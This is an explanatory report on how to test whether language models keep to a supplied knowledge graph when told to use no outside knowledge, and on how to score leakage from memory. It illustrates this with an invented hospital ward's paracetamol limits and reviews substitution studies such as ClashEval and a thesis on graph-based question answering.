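# Testing whether language models keep to a supplied graph when told to use no outside knowledge

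## The task, the instruction and what would break it

A knowledge graph is a collection of facts in which each fact links two things by a named relation, such as a drug and its dose limit. Many question-answering systems copy part of a graph into the prompt of a large language model (a program trained on a large body of text to write replies) and tell the model to answer from those facts alone. But the model also learned facts in training, and because the instruction to leave them out is only text in the prompt, the model may not follow it. To check whether it does, a tester needs questions for which the graph and the model's training give different answers. The tester also has to decide beforehand what counts as following the instruction, and this is harder than it sounds.

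### Triples, graphs and retrieval

Each fact in a knowledge graph is a triple: a subject, a relation and an object. Here is part of the graph of an invented hospital ward:

```
(paracetamol, maximum daily dose on this ward, 3 g)
(ibuprofen, maximum daily dose on this ward, 1.2 g)
(co-codamol, contains, paracetamol)
(Anna Hale, married to, Tom Hale)
```

The order inside a triple matters. The painkiller co-codamol contains paracetamol, along with codeine, but paracetamol does not contain co-codamol. Triples that mention the same entity connect at that entity, which makes the collection a graph. In a drawing of the graph, the entities are points ("nodes") and the relations are labelled arrows ("edges"), and paracetamol is a point where two arrows meet.

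A language model takes in text, so the graph has to be converted to text first, and there is no standard way to do this. A list of bracketed triples like the one above works, and so do plain sentences. *Authoritative Answers*, a lesson from the graph database company Neo4j, gives the model a query result as paired fields and values, with "Woody" as the role and "Tom Hanks" as the actor. LangChain, a software library for building applications on language models, uses arrows, as in `(:Person)-[:DIRECTED]->(:Movie)`. That line is part of the graph's schema, which lists the kinds of link the graph can hold, so it contains no fact about any particular film.

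Such material usually gets into a prompt through retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. A hospital's records are too long for the limited amount of text a model can process at once (its context window), so the system searches for the records relevant to the question, adds them to the prompt, and has the model write the answer. GraphRAG searches a graph instead. *From Local to Global* (Edge, Trinh and colleagues, 2024) used the name for a fairly elaborate pipeline. A language model goes through the source documents in chunks and lists the entities and relationships in each, with a short description of every one. The system merges repeated mentions into nodes and edges, sorts the graph into clusters of closely related entities, and has the model summarise each cluster in advance. When a question arrives, the model drafts partial answers from the summaries and combines them into a final one.

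Other systems put parts of the graph directly into the prompt. This simpler design is better for testing because a tester can change one triple and know that the rest of the prompt is the same. In this design, the supplied graph is the set of facts in the prompt, whatever search found them.

Edge and colleagues write that in ordinary RAG the generated answer "uses only the information in those retrieved records". This is a fair description of what designers intend, but nothing in the system enforces it. A model stores what it learned in training in its weights, the numbers that turn an input text into an output text. Researchers call this store parametric knowledge, because the weights are the model's parameters; this report calls it memory. The same weights hold the ability to parse an English sentence and the fact that adults should not exceed 4 g of paracetamol a day, and a prompt cannot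 delete the fact while keeping the ability. The model therefore still has its memory when it processes the graph and the instruction.

### How developers word the instruction

A no-outside-knowledge instruction can be very short. Anthropic's *Reduce hallucinations* recommends telling the model to use the provided documents and not its general knowledge. OpenAI's *Using GPT-4.1* suggests "Only use the documents in the provided External Context to answer the User Query", and adds a fixed refusal sentence for the model to give when the context lacks the answer, even if the user insists. Google Cloud's *Gemini 3 prompting guide* is much stricter. It tells the model to "not access or utilize your own knowledge or common sense" and to report the facts exactly as they appear, without any inference.

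Makers of graph software often go further and tell the model that the supplied material is authoritative. Neo4j teaches one prompt for similarity search and another for graph database queries. A similarity search can return a passage that resembles the question but does not answer it, so the first prompt tells the model to admit when it does not know. A database query returns the answer itself if the query was right, so the second prompt tells the model to treat the source as authoritative and never to doubt it or correct it from pre-trained knowledge. LangChain's *create_neptune_opencypher_qa_chain*, a ready-made function for answering questions from a graph database, uses nearly the same wording as the second prompt by default, so a developer who never looks at the prompt gives a no-outside-knowledge instruction without knowing it.

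The ban on corrections addresses a problem that the ban on outside knowledge may not. A model told only to "use the context" might treat an odd-looking figure in the graph as a typing error and change it, since that instruction doesn't explicitly forbid corrections.

One reason to give such an instruction is that local rules can differ from general ones. For adults in general, the NHS's *Paracetamol for adults*, last reviewed in March 2026, sets a limit of eight 500 mg tablets or four 1 g tablets in 24 hours, or 4 g in total. NHS Fife (2025), a Scottish health board, gives the limit as 4000 mg. Both also advise that people under 50 kg may need less, and local guidance can specify how much less. Frimley ICB (2025), an NHS body that plans care for one part of England, limits the daily dose to 3 g for patients of 41 to 49 kg and 2 g for those of 40 kg or less, and mentions deaths among patients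 under 50 kg who were prescribed 1 g four times a day. The invented ward, where we can imagine many patients are frail and underweight, sets a 3 g limit for everyone. A nurse who asks the ward's system for its limit wants that figure, but the public text that models train on repeatedly gives 4 g and doesn't include the ward's limit.

A second reason is that the data may be private. Edge and colleagues present RAG as a way to answer questions about document collections that are private or were not in the model's training data. Anna Hale's chart was not in the training data, so anything the model adds to it from training can only be a general fact about patients or a guess.

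The instruction also helps with auditing. If every claim in an answer comes from the supplied graph, a reviewer can match each one to a triple and strike out any that has no match. Anthropic recommends a similar procedure for documents, in which the model looks for a quotation to support each claim and removes claims that have none, but it warns that its techniques reduce false statements without eliminating them. The stock graph prompts from Neo4j and LangChain make auditing harder by telling the model not to mention that its answer rests on the supplied information. This makes the answer read more naturally, but it removes the one phrase that might have hinted at the answer's source.

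### Agreement, conflict and silence

Suppose a nurse asks, "What is the maximum daily dose of paracetamol on this ward?" and the model answers 4 g in a closed-book test, where the prompt contains no graph. The supplied graph can relate to this memory answer in one of three ways.

| Graph condition | What the supplied graph contains | Obedient response | Answer from memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with memory | (paracetamol, maximum daily dose on this ward, 4 g) | 4 g | 4 g |
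| Conflicts with memory | (paracetamol, maximum daily dose on this ward, 3 g) | 3 g | 4 g |
| Silent | No paracetamol limit | The graph does not give a limit | 4 g |

The right-hand column is the same in every row. A model that ignored the graph would give the same answer all three times, and this failure would be visible only with the conflicting graph and the graph that doesn't contain the answer.

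Whether a graph conflicts with memory depends on the model as well as the graph. If a model had trained on a lot of guidance about underweight patients and answered 3 g in the closed-book test, the ward's real triple would agree with its memory, and the tester would need a different number to create a conflict. The closed-book test therefore has to come first, for each model and each question. A tester who instead looks up the true answer and assumes the model knows it will misclassify some questions.

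A graph that lacks the answer is usually not empty. With the paracetamol limit removed, the ward's graph still has a limit of 1.2 g for ibuprofen. A model that gives 1.2 g as the paracetamol limit has misread the graph. Answering 4 g is leakage, which means using parametric knowledge although the instruction forbids it. A model that follows the instruction will abstain, saying that the graph does not contain the answer. Neo4j handles empty graphs partly in code, which puts the words "I don't know" in place of the context. The code checks only whether the context is empty, so a graph with a limit for ibuprofen but none for paracetamol goes to the model as normal, and the instruction is the only safeguard.

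A model can also confuse "not in the graph" with "false". Google Cloud's strict wording tells the model to treat anything the context omits as "completely untruthful" and, a sentence later, to reply that the information is not available. If the model is asked whether the ward limits aspirin, and the graph doesn't mention aspirin, the first instruction leads it to answer "no" and the second to say that the graph has nothing about aspirin. Answering "no" is justified for some databases, because their owners guarantee that the list is complete. Without such a guarantee in the prompt, it is safer to count abstention as the obedient response.

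Real answers don't always fit the table neatly. For example, "The limit on this ward is 3 g, lower than the usual 4 g" gives the graph's answer but also leaks outside knowledge, because no triple supports the second half. A scorer who only looks for the right number will pass it.

### What the model may still know

A model cannot literally obey a ban on using its own knowledge and common sense, because it needs some of that knowledge to read the question. The test therefore has to distinguish the knowledge a model needs to use the graph from knowledge that adds to the graph.

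A single Google Cloud page gives conflicting advice on inference. It warns that a blanket "do not infer" can make the model fail at basic logic and arithmetic, or fail to combine information from different parts of a document. It suggests telling the model to calculate and deduce from the provided text but to use no external information. Further down, however, it gives a strict wording that tells the model not to infer from the provided facts. If a question asks for the ward's limit in milligrams, the correct answer under the first wording is 3000 mg. Under the second, read strictly, the model should answer "3 g" or refuse, because "3000 mg" appears nowhere in the supplied material. OpenAI recognises the same difficulty and offers a looser alternative, which lets the model use some basic knowledge of its own when it is confident, because it sometimes needs that knowledge to connect concepts.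 This is reasonable for many products, but it permits the outside knowledge that a leakage test is meant to detect, since a model can be perfectly confident that the maximum is 4 g.

A workable rule lets the model use the language of the graph and the question, the arithmetic and units needed to handle quantities, and the logic needed to join triples. It forbids any further fact about the things in the graph. For example, the ward's graph contains the facts that co-codamol contains paracetamol and that paracetamol has a limit of 3 g. The model can join these triples to warn that the paracetamol in a patient's co-codamol counts towards the 3 g. No triple states that conclusion, but it follows from the two that are there. If the model still gives the warning after the co-codamol triple is deleted, it has used its own knowledge of pharmacology. This is leakage, even though the warning is true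 and the NHS gives the same sort of advice about cold and flu remedies that contain paracetamol.

The ward's graph has no tablet strength, so "How many tablets a day is that?" is a neater test, because it seems to need only a division. Many people would answer six, which is right for 500 mg tablets, but according to the NHS the drug also comes in 1 g tablets, for which the answer is three. A model that answers six has divided correctly but taken the tablet strength from memory. A response that follows the instruction gives the limit in grams and points out that the strength is missing.

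Replacing the entities' names with meaningless codes, while keeping the relation words, is a rough test of whether an inference relies on outside knowledge about those entities. In most cases, an inference that doesn't will still hold. "D17 has a limit of 3 g" still converts to 3000 mg, and "D22 contains D17" still connects D22 to that limit. But the inference that D17's tablets are 500 mg fails, because it depends on knowing which drug D17 is.

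The symmetry of marriage passes this test. Suppose the graph contains (Anna Hale, married to, Tom Hale) and someone asks whom Tom is married to. No triple states the reverse relation, but anyone who understands "married to" can answer, even if the two people are called P3 and P4. The inference is permitted because the symmetry is part of the phrase's meaning. Reversing "treats" or "reports to" would be wrong, and knowing English includes knowing which relations can be reversed. The model may not go on to conclude that Tom is Anna's next of kin for the hospital's purposes, because that depends on a rule about who counts, which is not in the graph. Google Cloud's strictest wording bans even the symmetric step, so a developer who adopts it should count an abstention on the question about Tom as obedience.

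A model fails the test if it guesses a drug's class from its name. Suppose the graph mentions bisoprolol but doesn't say what kind of drug it is. The ending "-olol" strongly suggests, correctly, that it is a beta blocker, a type of heart drug. Replacing the name with D31 removes the hint. The instruction is meant to exclude specialist knowledge such as drug naming schemes, though one could argue that a suffix is part of the language and that a pharmacist reads "-olol" much as anyone reads "-less" in "painless". Guesses based on names can also be wrong. Nystatin treats fungal infections, although its name ends like those of the statins, which lower cholesterol.

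The line is hard to apply to ambiguous or alternative names. A patient's relative might ask about the limit for Panadol when the graph lists only paracetamol. That Panadol is a brand of paracetamol is a fact about the drug, so using it is forbidden under the test of codes. Yet a ward system that cannot connect the two names is close to useless, and most people would not consider the connection outside knowledge. Abbreviations are harder still, because "MS" in a drug chart can stand for morphine sulfate or magnesium sulfate. A neighbouring triple such as (MS, given for, pain) suggests morphine only to a reader who already knows what morphine does. The strict response is therefore to report what the graph has on MS and ask which drug the user means.

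It is better to add (Panadol, brand name of, paracetamol) to the graph, so that the disputed fact becomes a supplied one. Graph builders cannot count on software to do this. Edge and colleagues, for instance, merged entities in their analysis only where the extracted names matched exactly, which would leave Panadol and paracetamol as two unconnected nodes, though they note that looser matching is possible. If a tester cannot add the missing link, the question is best left out of the leakage count, since two careful people could score it differently.

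### Why a correct answer proves little

In the example where the graph agrees with the model's memory, both give 4 g, and the model answers 4 g. It may have taken the answer from the triple, recalled it without using the graph, or recalled it and used the triple as confirmation. The output is the same in all three cases. Asking for a citation does not distinguish them, because a model that answered from memory can still cite the matching triple. The citation shows that the graph supports the answer, but not that the answer came from the graph.

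A little algebra shows how badly accuracy does as a measure of obedience. Suppose that every fact in the graph is true, and that the model never misreads a triple when it uses one. Let *o* be the share of questions that the model answers from the graph, and *m* the share of the remaining questions that its memory gets right. Then

accuracy = *o* + (1 − *o*) × *m*

If memory is right 95 per cent of the time, a model that always uses the graph scores 100 per cent and a model that never uses it scores 95. Noise could easily hide that five-point difference. If memory is right every time, accuracy is 100 per cent whatever the value of *o*. Accuracy therefore reveals less about whether the model used the graph as its memory becomes more reliable. This is why tests use altered graphs. If the graph answer and the memory answer differ on every question, and only the graph answer counts as correct,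 answers from memory score nothing, the second term disappears, and the score equals *o*. This is a simplification, since a real model can blend the two sources or misread a line.

This mistake is easy to make. Neo4j's lesson comes with three automatic checks for the student's code. One, meant to confirm that the model uses the context, asks who directed *The Matrix*, supplies the names Lana and Lilly Wachowski, and has a language model judge whether the reply answers the question. A model that remembers the film would pass without using the context. Another check supplies no context and expects no answer, which is a fair test of whether the model holds back. The last asks about a role in an apparently made-up film, which the model can't answer from memory. None of the three supplies context that contradicts what the model learned in training. The lesson is a teaching exercise and shouldn't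 be held to research standards, but a company that copied these checks for its own system would learn very little about leakage.

An answer is faithful if it follows from the supplied graph in the way the instruction allows, and true if it matches the world. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) distinguish the two in their scoring in *Do Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Adapt to Varying User Needs?*, and tell models to use the relevant supplied information even when it is incorrect. If a clerk types 30 g into the ward's graph, the faithful answer is "30 g", even though it is dangerous. If the graph gives no limit and the model answers that adults should not exceed 4 g, the answer is true but unfaithful.

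In the running example, the ward's limit of 3 g and the general maximum of 4 g are both correct. They compete only because the question asks about the ward, and a model that leaks outside knowledge will answer with the general maximum. The words "on this ward" must therefore appear in both the question and the triple. If the question omits them, a model that answers 4 g may have taken it to be about adults in general.

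## Changing facts in the graph to see which answer the model gives

A tester can find out which source a model used by replacing the answer in the graph with a different one and asking the question again. Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, developed this method for written passages and called it substitution. In their opening example, an altered passage has the United States declaring war on Taiwan in 1917. When asked whom the United States fought in the First World War, the model still answers Germany. The method suits graphs even better than passages, because a program can replace a name in a triple without breaking the grammar of a sentence.

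### Running the test

The tester first asks every question closed-book, preferably several times, and keeps the ones the model answers consistently. The tester then asks those questions with the unaltered graph and drops any the model can't answer even when the graph doesn't conflict with what it remembers. Longpre and colleagues skipped the closed-book step and kept every question the model answered correctly when given the original passage, which a model can do by reading the passage, without remembering the answer. *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) describes the resulting problem. When few replies match the original answer, the model may be following the altered text, or it may never have known the original answer.

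Suppose the question is "Which painkiller does co-codamol contain besides codeine?" and the model answers "paracetamol" without a graph. The tester changes paracetamol to aspirin throughout the ward's graph:

```
(aspirin, maximum daily dose on this ward, 3 g)
(ibuprofen, maximum daily dose on this ward, 1.2 g)
(co-codamol, contains, aspirin)
(Anna Hale, married to, Tom Hale)
```

The graph answer is now aspirin, and the memory answer is still paracetamol. Both triples containing "paracetamol" had to change, because if the word had stayed in the first line, a model that answered "paracetamol" might have read the wrong triple. With the word gone from the prompt, a model that gives that answer almost certainly got it from memory.

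Ibuprofen would have been a bad replacement because it is already in the ward's graph and would end up with two different limits. The tester should replace a name throughout the graph but change a number such as 3 g only in the triple that answers the question, since another drug may have the same limit. A renamed entity also keeps its links to other entities, which can reveal the original name. If the graph had included Panadol, a brand name for paracetamol, the altered version would make Panadol a brand of aspirin, and the model could work out which drug had been replaced. The tester should remove such clues from both versions of the graph so that they still match.

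When the facts change, everything else has to stay the same, including the order of the triples and the wording of the question. *MemoReason* (2026) criticises earlier tests for changing more than the facts. Some compared an invented dataset with a different factual one, and the two may have differed in difficulty for other reasons. Others rewrote whole passages, which changed the sentence structure and sometimes the reasoning needed.

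Finally, the tester supplies the altered graph with the no-outside-knowledge instruction and sorts the replies. "Aspirin" is the graph answer and "paracetamol" the memory answer. Anything else counts as "other", including "ibuprofen", a refusal, or a complaint that the graph looks wrong. The tester should decide in advance how to count a reply such as "aspirin, although co-codamol normally contains paracetamol". The simplest option is to count it as a graph answer here and leave the second half to a claim-by-claim check.

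### Counting the replies

Suppose the model knew 140 of the questions in the closed-book test, and that on the altered graphs it gives 98 graph answers, 28 memory answers and 14 others. The leakage rate is the memory answers divided by all the questions. Longpre and colleagues used a slightly different measure, the memorization ratio, which leaves out the "other" replies:

leakage rate = 28 / 140 = 20%

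memorization ratio = memory / (memory + graph) = 28 / (28 + 98) = 22%

With 140 questions, the 95 per cent interval for the leakage rate runs from about 14 to 27 per cent (by the Wilson method for proportions), so a second model that leaked on 25 per cent of the same number of questions would not be clearly worse. Halving the width of the interval would take roughly four times as many questions.

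The two measures are close here because there are few "other" replies. When there are many, the ratio can make muddled answers look like leakage, or hide leakage that the scorer missed. If all 14 "other" replies here were memory answers in words that the scorer didn't recognise, the leakage rate would be 30 per cent. Longpre and colleagues read 40 "other" replies to passages in which they had replaced the answer with another of the same type. Their scorer required an exact match, and a fifth of these replies were versions of the original or the substitute answer, such as "the astros" for "the Houston Astros". The model had made up nearly half. In one case the altered passage gave the meaning of "El Pollo Loco" as "Chile", and the model answered "the oiled bird".

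The editing itself may cause some of this confusion. As a control, Longpre and colleagues also replaced answers with other names for the same thing, such as changing Saint Peter to Simon Peter, so that there was no conflict. Even then, the model gave neither name at least 15 per cent of the time. In the ward's graph, the equivalent would be replacing paracetamol with acetaminophen, its American name. If "other" replies are just as common after that change, the conflict isn't what causes them.

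### What the early tests found

Longpre and colleagues trained question-answering models on either Natural Questions, a set of general questions, or NewsQA, a set of questions about news stories, and tested them on the altered passages. The model trained on Natural Questions rarely gave the substitute answer more than half the time, and it gave the original answer on up to 20 per cent of questions. The model trained on NewsQA gave the original answer on up to 75 per cent. Larger models did worse. On questions that resembled the training data, the memorization ratio rose from under 15 per cent for a model with 60 million parameters to at least 50 per cent for one with 11 billion.

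The ratio depended heavily on whether the answer had appeared in training. For the Natural Questions model, it was 27 per cent on new questions whose answers had appeared there and under 2 per cent on questions whose answers had not. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) used the same ratio on a model trained with several passages per question and found less than 3.6 per cent on Natural Questions. These models were specialised readers that learned their task from examples and were never told to use only the supplied text. Their results show that substitution can expose answers from memory, but they are a poor guide to how often a modern chat model will answer from memory when told not to.

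The way altered facts are presented may also affect whether models follow them. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) contrasts the 2021 results with a later study by Xie and colleagues in which, by its account, models followed false passages 96 per cent of the time. It attributes the difference to the quality of the evidence, since the later passages argued fluently for the false answer while the earlier ones only had a name swapped. If that is right, models may follow altered graphs less often than persuasive passages, because a bare triple states a fact without arguing for it.

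In *ClashEval* (NeurIPS 2024), Wu, Wu and Zou extended the method to general chat models, including GPT-4o and Claude Opus. Their questions cover six domains: drug dosages, news, sports records, dates, names and places. The abstract gives the total as over 1,200 and the main text as 1,294, but the counts for the six domains add up to 1,278. They made a range of replacements for each answer instead of just one. They multiplied numbers by factors from 0.1 to 10, moved years by up to a century, and changed names slightly, significantly or comically. For example, Bob Green could become Rob Greene, Bilgorn Grevalle or Blob Lawnface.

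They scored the replies with two measures:

- Prior bias is the probability that the model answers wrongly when the document is right and its closed-book answer was wrong.
- Context bias is the probability that the model answers wrongly when the document is wrong and its closed-book answer was right.

Wu and colleagues count wrong answers as faults in both measures because they wanted the model to choose which source to rely on. In a leakage test, the model is supposed to follow the altered document, so a high context bias is a good result.

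When GPT-4o's memory was right and the document was wrong, it gave the document's answer 60.8 per cent of the time, its own answer 32.7 per cent and something else 6.5 per cent. Claude Opus kept its own answer in 58.5 per cent of such cases. The main runs used an ordinary retrieval prompt, and the researchers tried a stricter wording separately, so these results don't count as breaches of a strict ban. The choice between leakage rate and memorization ratio can change how models rank. Llama-3 gave its memory answer less often than GPT-3.5 (20.8 against 23.7 per cent), but its memorization ratio is slightly higher (28.2 against 27.5 per cent) because more of its replies matched neither source.

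The paper elsewhere gives GPT-4o's context bias as 30.4 per cent, half of 60.8, and the other five models' figures are also halved. The lower figures are probably shares of all the conflict cases, half of which would be cases where the document was right. Only the higher figures fit the paper's definition.

In ClashEval, models were less likely to adopt an altered answer the further it was from the truth, and when they had been confident in their closed-book answer. A test that uses only replacements far from the truth, or only very famous facts, will therefore produce more answers from memory than ordinary use would. When the researchers added four similar documents to the prompt, GPT-4o kept its own correct answer in 53.5 per cent of cases, up from 35.5 per cent. Some of the extra documents may have repeated the true answer, which is another reason to replace an entity everywhere in a graph.

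### A test on graphs with the instruction in place

In his master's thesis, *Measuring Contextual Adherence in LLM-based Reasoning over Knowledge Graphs* (Politecnico di Milano, academic year 2025–2026), Dell'Oro applied this approach to graphs and told the model to use only the graph it was given. He started from WebQSP, a benchmark that comes with a graph for each question, and kept 1,462 of its 1,628 questions. He dropped the rest, including 11 whose answer also appeared as an entity in the question. The graphs average about 1,400 entities and 3,900 triples.

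He made four altered versions of every graph, changing each answer entity wherever it occurred. For most answers, including names and places, a language model wrote a slight, a significant and a comical replacement. The example in its prompt changes Benjamin Franklin to Thomas Washington, Yi Zhou and Benjamjam Franklerford, respectively. The fourth version replaced the answer with a meaningless string of eight characters taken from a hash (a code that a program computes from a text). He shifted the few answers that were years or numbers by set amounts instead, such as 3, 30 or 100 years.

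The model that writes the answer gets only paths from the graph. A path is a chain of triples that starts from an entity in the question, such as Rift Valley Province → country → Kenya → currency used → Kenyan shilling. Dell’Oro compared three published methods of finding these paths.

In Reasoning on Graphs, a small, specially trained language model reads the question and proposes up to three chains of relations, such as "country, then currency used", without looking at the graph. A search program follows each chain through the graph and collects every path that fits. A general-purpose model then answers from the collected paths. Since the small model proposes only relations, changing the names of entities has almost no effect on what the search finds.

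Graph-Constrained Reasoning also uses a small model to find paths and a larger one to answer, but its small model writes ten complete paths and can write only paths that exist in the graph.

In Think-on-Graph, the model that answers the question also searches the graph. At each step it picks the most promising relations, then the most promising entities they lead to, and then judges whether it has enough information to answer. In the thesis, the model could follow up to three paths at once, each up to three steps long.

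For Reasoning on Graphs and Graph-Constrained Reasoning, the final prompt included a warning that the answer might look incorrect or incomprehensible and an instruction to answer "based solely on the reasoning paths". GPT-4.1-nano, a small and cheap model, answered all 1,462 questions, while the full GPT-4.1 answered only 86 because of the cost. In the closed-book test, GPT-4.1-nano got 58 per cent right and GPT-4.1 got 76 per cent.

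The thesis calls a reply adherent if it matches the altered answer, which is the one in the graph, and resistant if it matches the original answer, which is roughly the model's answer from memory. The table gives the percentage of each, and the remaining replies matched neither answer. A question is "known" if the model answered it correctly closed-book and at least one correct path reached the prompt.

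| Model | Method | Alteration | All: graph answer | All: memory answer | Known: graph answer | Known: memory answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | Graph-Constrained Reasoning | Slight | 64 | 10 | 72 | 11 |
| | | Significant | 52 | 11 | 59 | 13 |
| | | Comical | 63 | 10 | 69 | 12 |
| | | Hash | 24 | 21 | 28 | 28 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | Reasoning on Graphs | Slight | 50 | 21 | 57 | 26 |
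| | | Significant | 39 | 20 | 46 | 24 |
| | | Comical | 42 | 25 | 50 | 31 |
| | | Hash | 7 | 35 | 8 | 50 |
| GPT-4.1 | Graph-Constrained Reasoning | Slight | 60 | 13 | 72 | 11 |
| | | Significant | 57 | 8 | 76 | 5 |
| | | Comical | 62 | 14 | 73 | 13 |
| | | Hash | 41 | 17 | 50 | 17 |
| GPT-4.1 | Reasoning on Graphs | Slight | 42 | 30 | 53 | 30 |
| | | Significant | 40 | 31 | 49 | 31 |
| | | Comical | 42 | 30 | 51 | 29 |
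| | | Hash | 14 | 57 | 16 | 67 |

The "known" columns measure leakage better, since a model can't leak an answer it doesn't have. Excluding the hashes, nano gave the memory answer on 11 to 13 per cent of known questions with Graph-Constrained Reasoning and on 24 to 31 per cent with Reasoning on Graphs. It could generally read the paths, since with unaltered graphs and a correct path it correctly answered 95 per cent of known questions with Graph-Constrained Reasoning and 93 per cent with Reasoning on Graphs. With Graph-Constrained Reasoning, a slight alteration cut the share of graph answers from 95 to 72 per cent. Only 11 per cent of replies gave the memory answer, and another 17 per cent matched neither answer.

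Dell'Oro also examined the replies on altered graphs that did not give the graph answer. In 70 to 86 per cent of these failures, depending on the model, the method and the alteration, the prompt contained a correct path. Excluding the questions with no correct path raised the share of graph answers by at most 8 percentage points, so better path-finding would fix only a small part of the problem.

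He concludes that the bottleneck is the answering model's ability to use the paths it gets. The numbers support this, but they don't show that the errors always come from memory. A prompt with one correct path may also contain nine that lead elsewhere, and the model may choose the wrong one. For nano with Graph-Constrained Reasoning, replies that matched neither answer outnumbered memory answers on all four kinds of altered graph.

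### How far to trust the thesis's numbers

The biggest problem is that the prompt tells the model to "Respond with the answer you consider most correct" a few lines before telling it to rely solely on the paths. The line was probably meant to make the model choose one answer when a question has several. But answering Benjamin Franklin instead of Benjamjam Franklerford could be a reasonable way to follow it. Some of the memory answers may therefore come from the contradictory prompt and not from a failure to follow instructions. The thesis also has no runs without the instruction to rely solely on the paths, so it cannot show whether that instruction reduced the memory answers at all.

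The gap between Reasoning on Graphs and Graph-Constrained Reasoning is also hard to interpret. The two methods supply different numbers of paths, and the instruction comes before the paths in Reasoning on Graphs but after them in Graph-Constrained Reasoning. Either difference could have affected how closely the model kept to the graph.

Some of the scoring is too loose. If a reply matches no answer exactly, the program accepts it if it contains an answer or is contained in one, and it checks the altered answers first. Suppose the original answer is "New York" and the altered one is "York". A model that answers "New York City" from memory is scored as following the graph, because its reply contains "York". This error is most likely with slight alterations, since they tend to resemble the original.

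Other errors hide leakage by putting answers from memory in the "incorrect" group. The scorer counts an answer as coming from memory only if it matches the benchmark's original answer, so it marks a mistaken answer from memory as incorrect. The benchmark's answer key is also sometimes incomplete, outdated or mistaken. Dell’Oro checked 100 closed-book replies that the program had marked wrong and found that 44 were correct but failed for one of these reasons. For example, the key did not accept "Patois (Jamaican Creole)" as a language of Jamaica. If the model gave that reply with an altered graph, the scorer would miss the leakage.

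The four kinds of alteration don't form a clear scale of distance from the truth. Nano followed graphs with comical changes more often than those with significant changes, which is odd if comical replacements are further from the truth. This is possibly because the prompt for significant changes to miscellaneous answers asked for a word from a different domain, which may no longer suit the question, whereas a comical name can still sound like a version of the original. The thesis also prints the same rewriting prompt for places as for people, including the requirement for a first and last name. This may only be an error in the appendix, but if the experiment used that prompt, up to 500 questions about places may have had a person's name as their graph answer.

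Hashes are a special case because a string of eight random characters looks like a database code or a data error. A model may skip it as noise even if it has no strong tendency to answer from memory. That could explain a refusal or a wrong entity from another path, but answers from memory still break the instruction to use only the graph, and the prompt had warned that the answer might be incomprehensible. Such answers rose to 50 per cent of known questions for nano with Reasoning on Graphs. These results show that models handle meaningless strings badly, but they shouldn't be included in an average leakage rate for graphs with ordinary names.

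The figures for GPT-4.1 are rough because they come from few questions. It could answer about 65 of its 86 questions from memory, and even fewer also had a correct path. With Graph-Constrained Reasoning, its rate of memory answers on slight alterations was 11 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval of 4 to 19 per cent. The table therefore doesn't show whether GPT-4.1 leaks more or less than nano.

Think-on-Graph's results should not count as evidence of disobedience, because the model's instructions include using its own knowledge. The prompt says to answer "with these triplets and your knowledge", and if the search reaches its maximum depth without enough evidence, the model is told to answer from memory. Where nano found a path in an altered graph, it gave the original answer 29 to 47 per cent of the time and the graph answer at most 4 per cent. Dell'Oro left Think-on-Graph out of the main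 comparison because it found no path for more than three quarters of the questions with nano and about half with GPT-4.1.

The thesis's comparison with ClashEval also needs correcting. It treats the share of graph answers on known questions as context bias, and compares this with 31.3 per cent for GPT-4o and 62.6 per cent for GPT-3.5. In the conference version of ClashEval, both numbers are for GPT-3.5, one from each of the two sets of figures. The GPT-4o figure that corresponds to 62.6 per cent is 60.8 per cent. The thesis places Reasoning on Graphs between the two older models, but its score is 46 to 57 per cent when the hashes are left out, which is below both.

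Despite these faults, the thesis is good evidence that this kind of instruction does not completely stop a model from using its memory. The scoring errors run in both directions and seem unlikely to account for a quarter or more of the replies with Reasoning on Graphs. The exact rates are less certain, and a cleaner prompt could well lower them.

### Tests on newer models

Two studies from 2026 tested models newer than GPT-4.1 on altered triples. *GRACE* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) built graphs from Wikidata, a public knowledge graph, for 4,028 questions and made five versions of each graph. One version replaces the answer. In the paper's example, the currency of the country whose capital is Paris changes from the euro to the French franc. The other four leave the graph intact, remove a necessary link, or add one of two kinds of distracting material. Given the graph and no further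 help, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B chose the right option 57 per cent of the time across all five versions. This average is not a leakage rate, because it combines failures to notice a missing link with failures to follow an altered answer.

The questions are also multiple choice, with four options that include the true answer, the replacement and "Insufficient information to answer". This avoids loose string matching, but it puts the true answer back into the prompt after the tester has removed it from the graph. A model that picks the true answer may have remembered it or guessed. The published checks for accepting a question cover the graph and the options but include no closed-book test, so a tester who wanted a leakage rate from these questions would have to add one.

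*Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?* (2026) found a much weaker effect. The researchers gave models true, false and fictional triples and had them write these out as text. Kimi K3, the main judge model, rated the texts from false triples only 0.05 points lower than those from true ones, on a scale of 1 to 5. With DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview as judge, the gap was three to four times larger, so the choice of judge accounted for most of the apparent conflict. Writing triples out is also an easier test than answering a question, because the model only has to restate its input. The facts were about local Czech and Slovak subjects, chosen because models are less likely to have learned them, so many of the false triples may not have contradicted anything the models had learned.

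## Changing the links: relation labels and causal arrows

Replacing an entity shows whether a model takes a name from the graph. The links need a separate test because a model can copy the right name without reading how the graph connects it. In the altered ward graph, co-codamol appears in only one triple, which links it to aspirin. A model that copies the other name from that triple answers correctly whether the relation label is "contains", "replaces" or "must never be taken with".

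For this test, the tester keeps the entities and changes the relations. Suppose the ward's graph has two triples about what ibuprofen does:

```
(ibuprofen, treats, pain)
(ibuprofen, can cause, stomach bleeding)
```

Swapping the two labels gives:

```
(ibuprofen, can cause, pain)
(ibuprofen, treats, stomach bleeding)
```

When asked what ibuprofen treats, a model that follows the altered graph would answer stomach bleeding, while a model that relies on memory would answer pain. Both are entities in the graph, so an automatic check that only looks for entity names would accept either answer.

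Unlike entity substitution, the swap leaves the answer the model would give from memory in the prompt, so a model that answers "pain" may only have read the wrong line. Running the triples in both orders helps rule this out, as does testing a copy of the graph that replaces ibuprofen with a code such as D17. If the model answers that D17 treats stomach bleeding but that ibuprofen treats pain, memory is the likely cause.

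A tester can also reverse a triple, so that paracetamol contains co-codamol. This test needs more than one kind of material. *Analysis of Inverse Relation Directionality in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the direction of a relation consistently affected how well models classified relations in the FewRel dataset but made little or no difference in TekGen, whether the entities were real or synthetic.

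### Wrong relations in conversation

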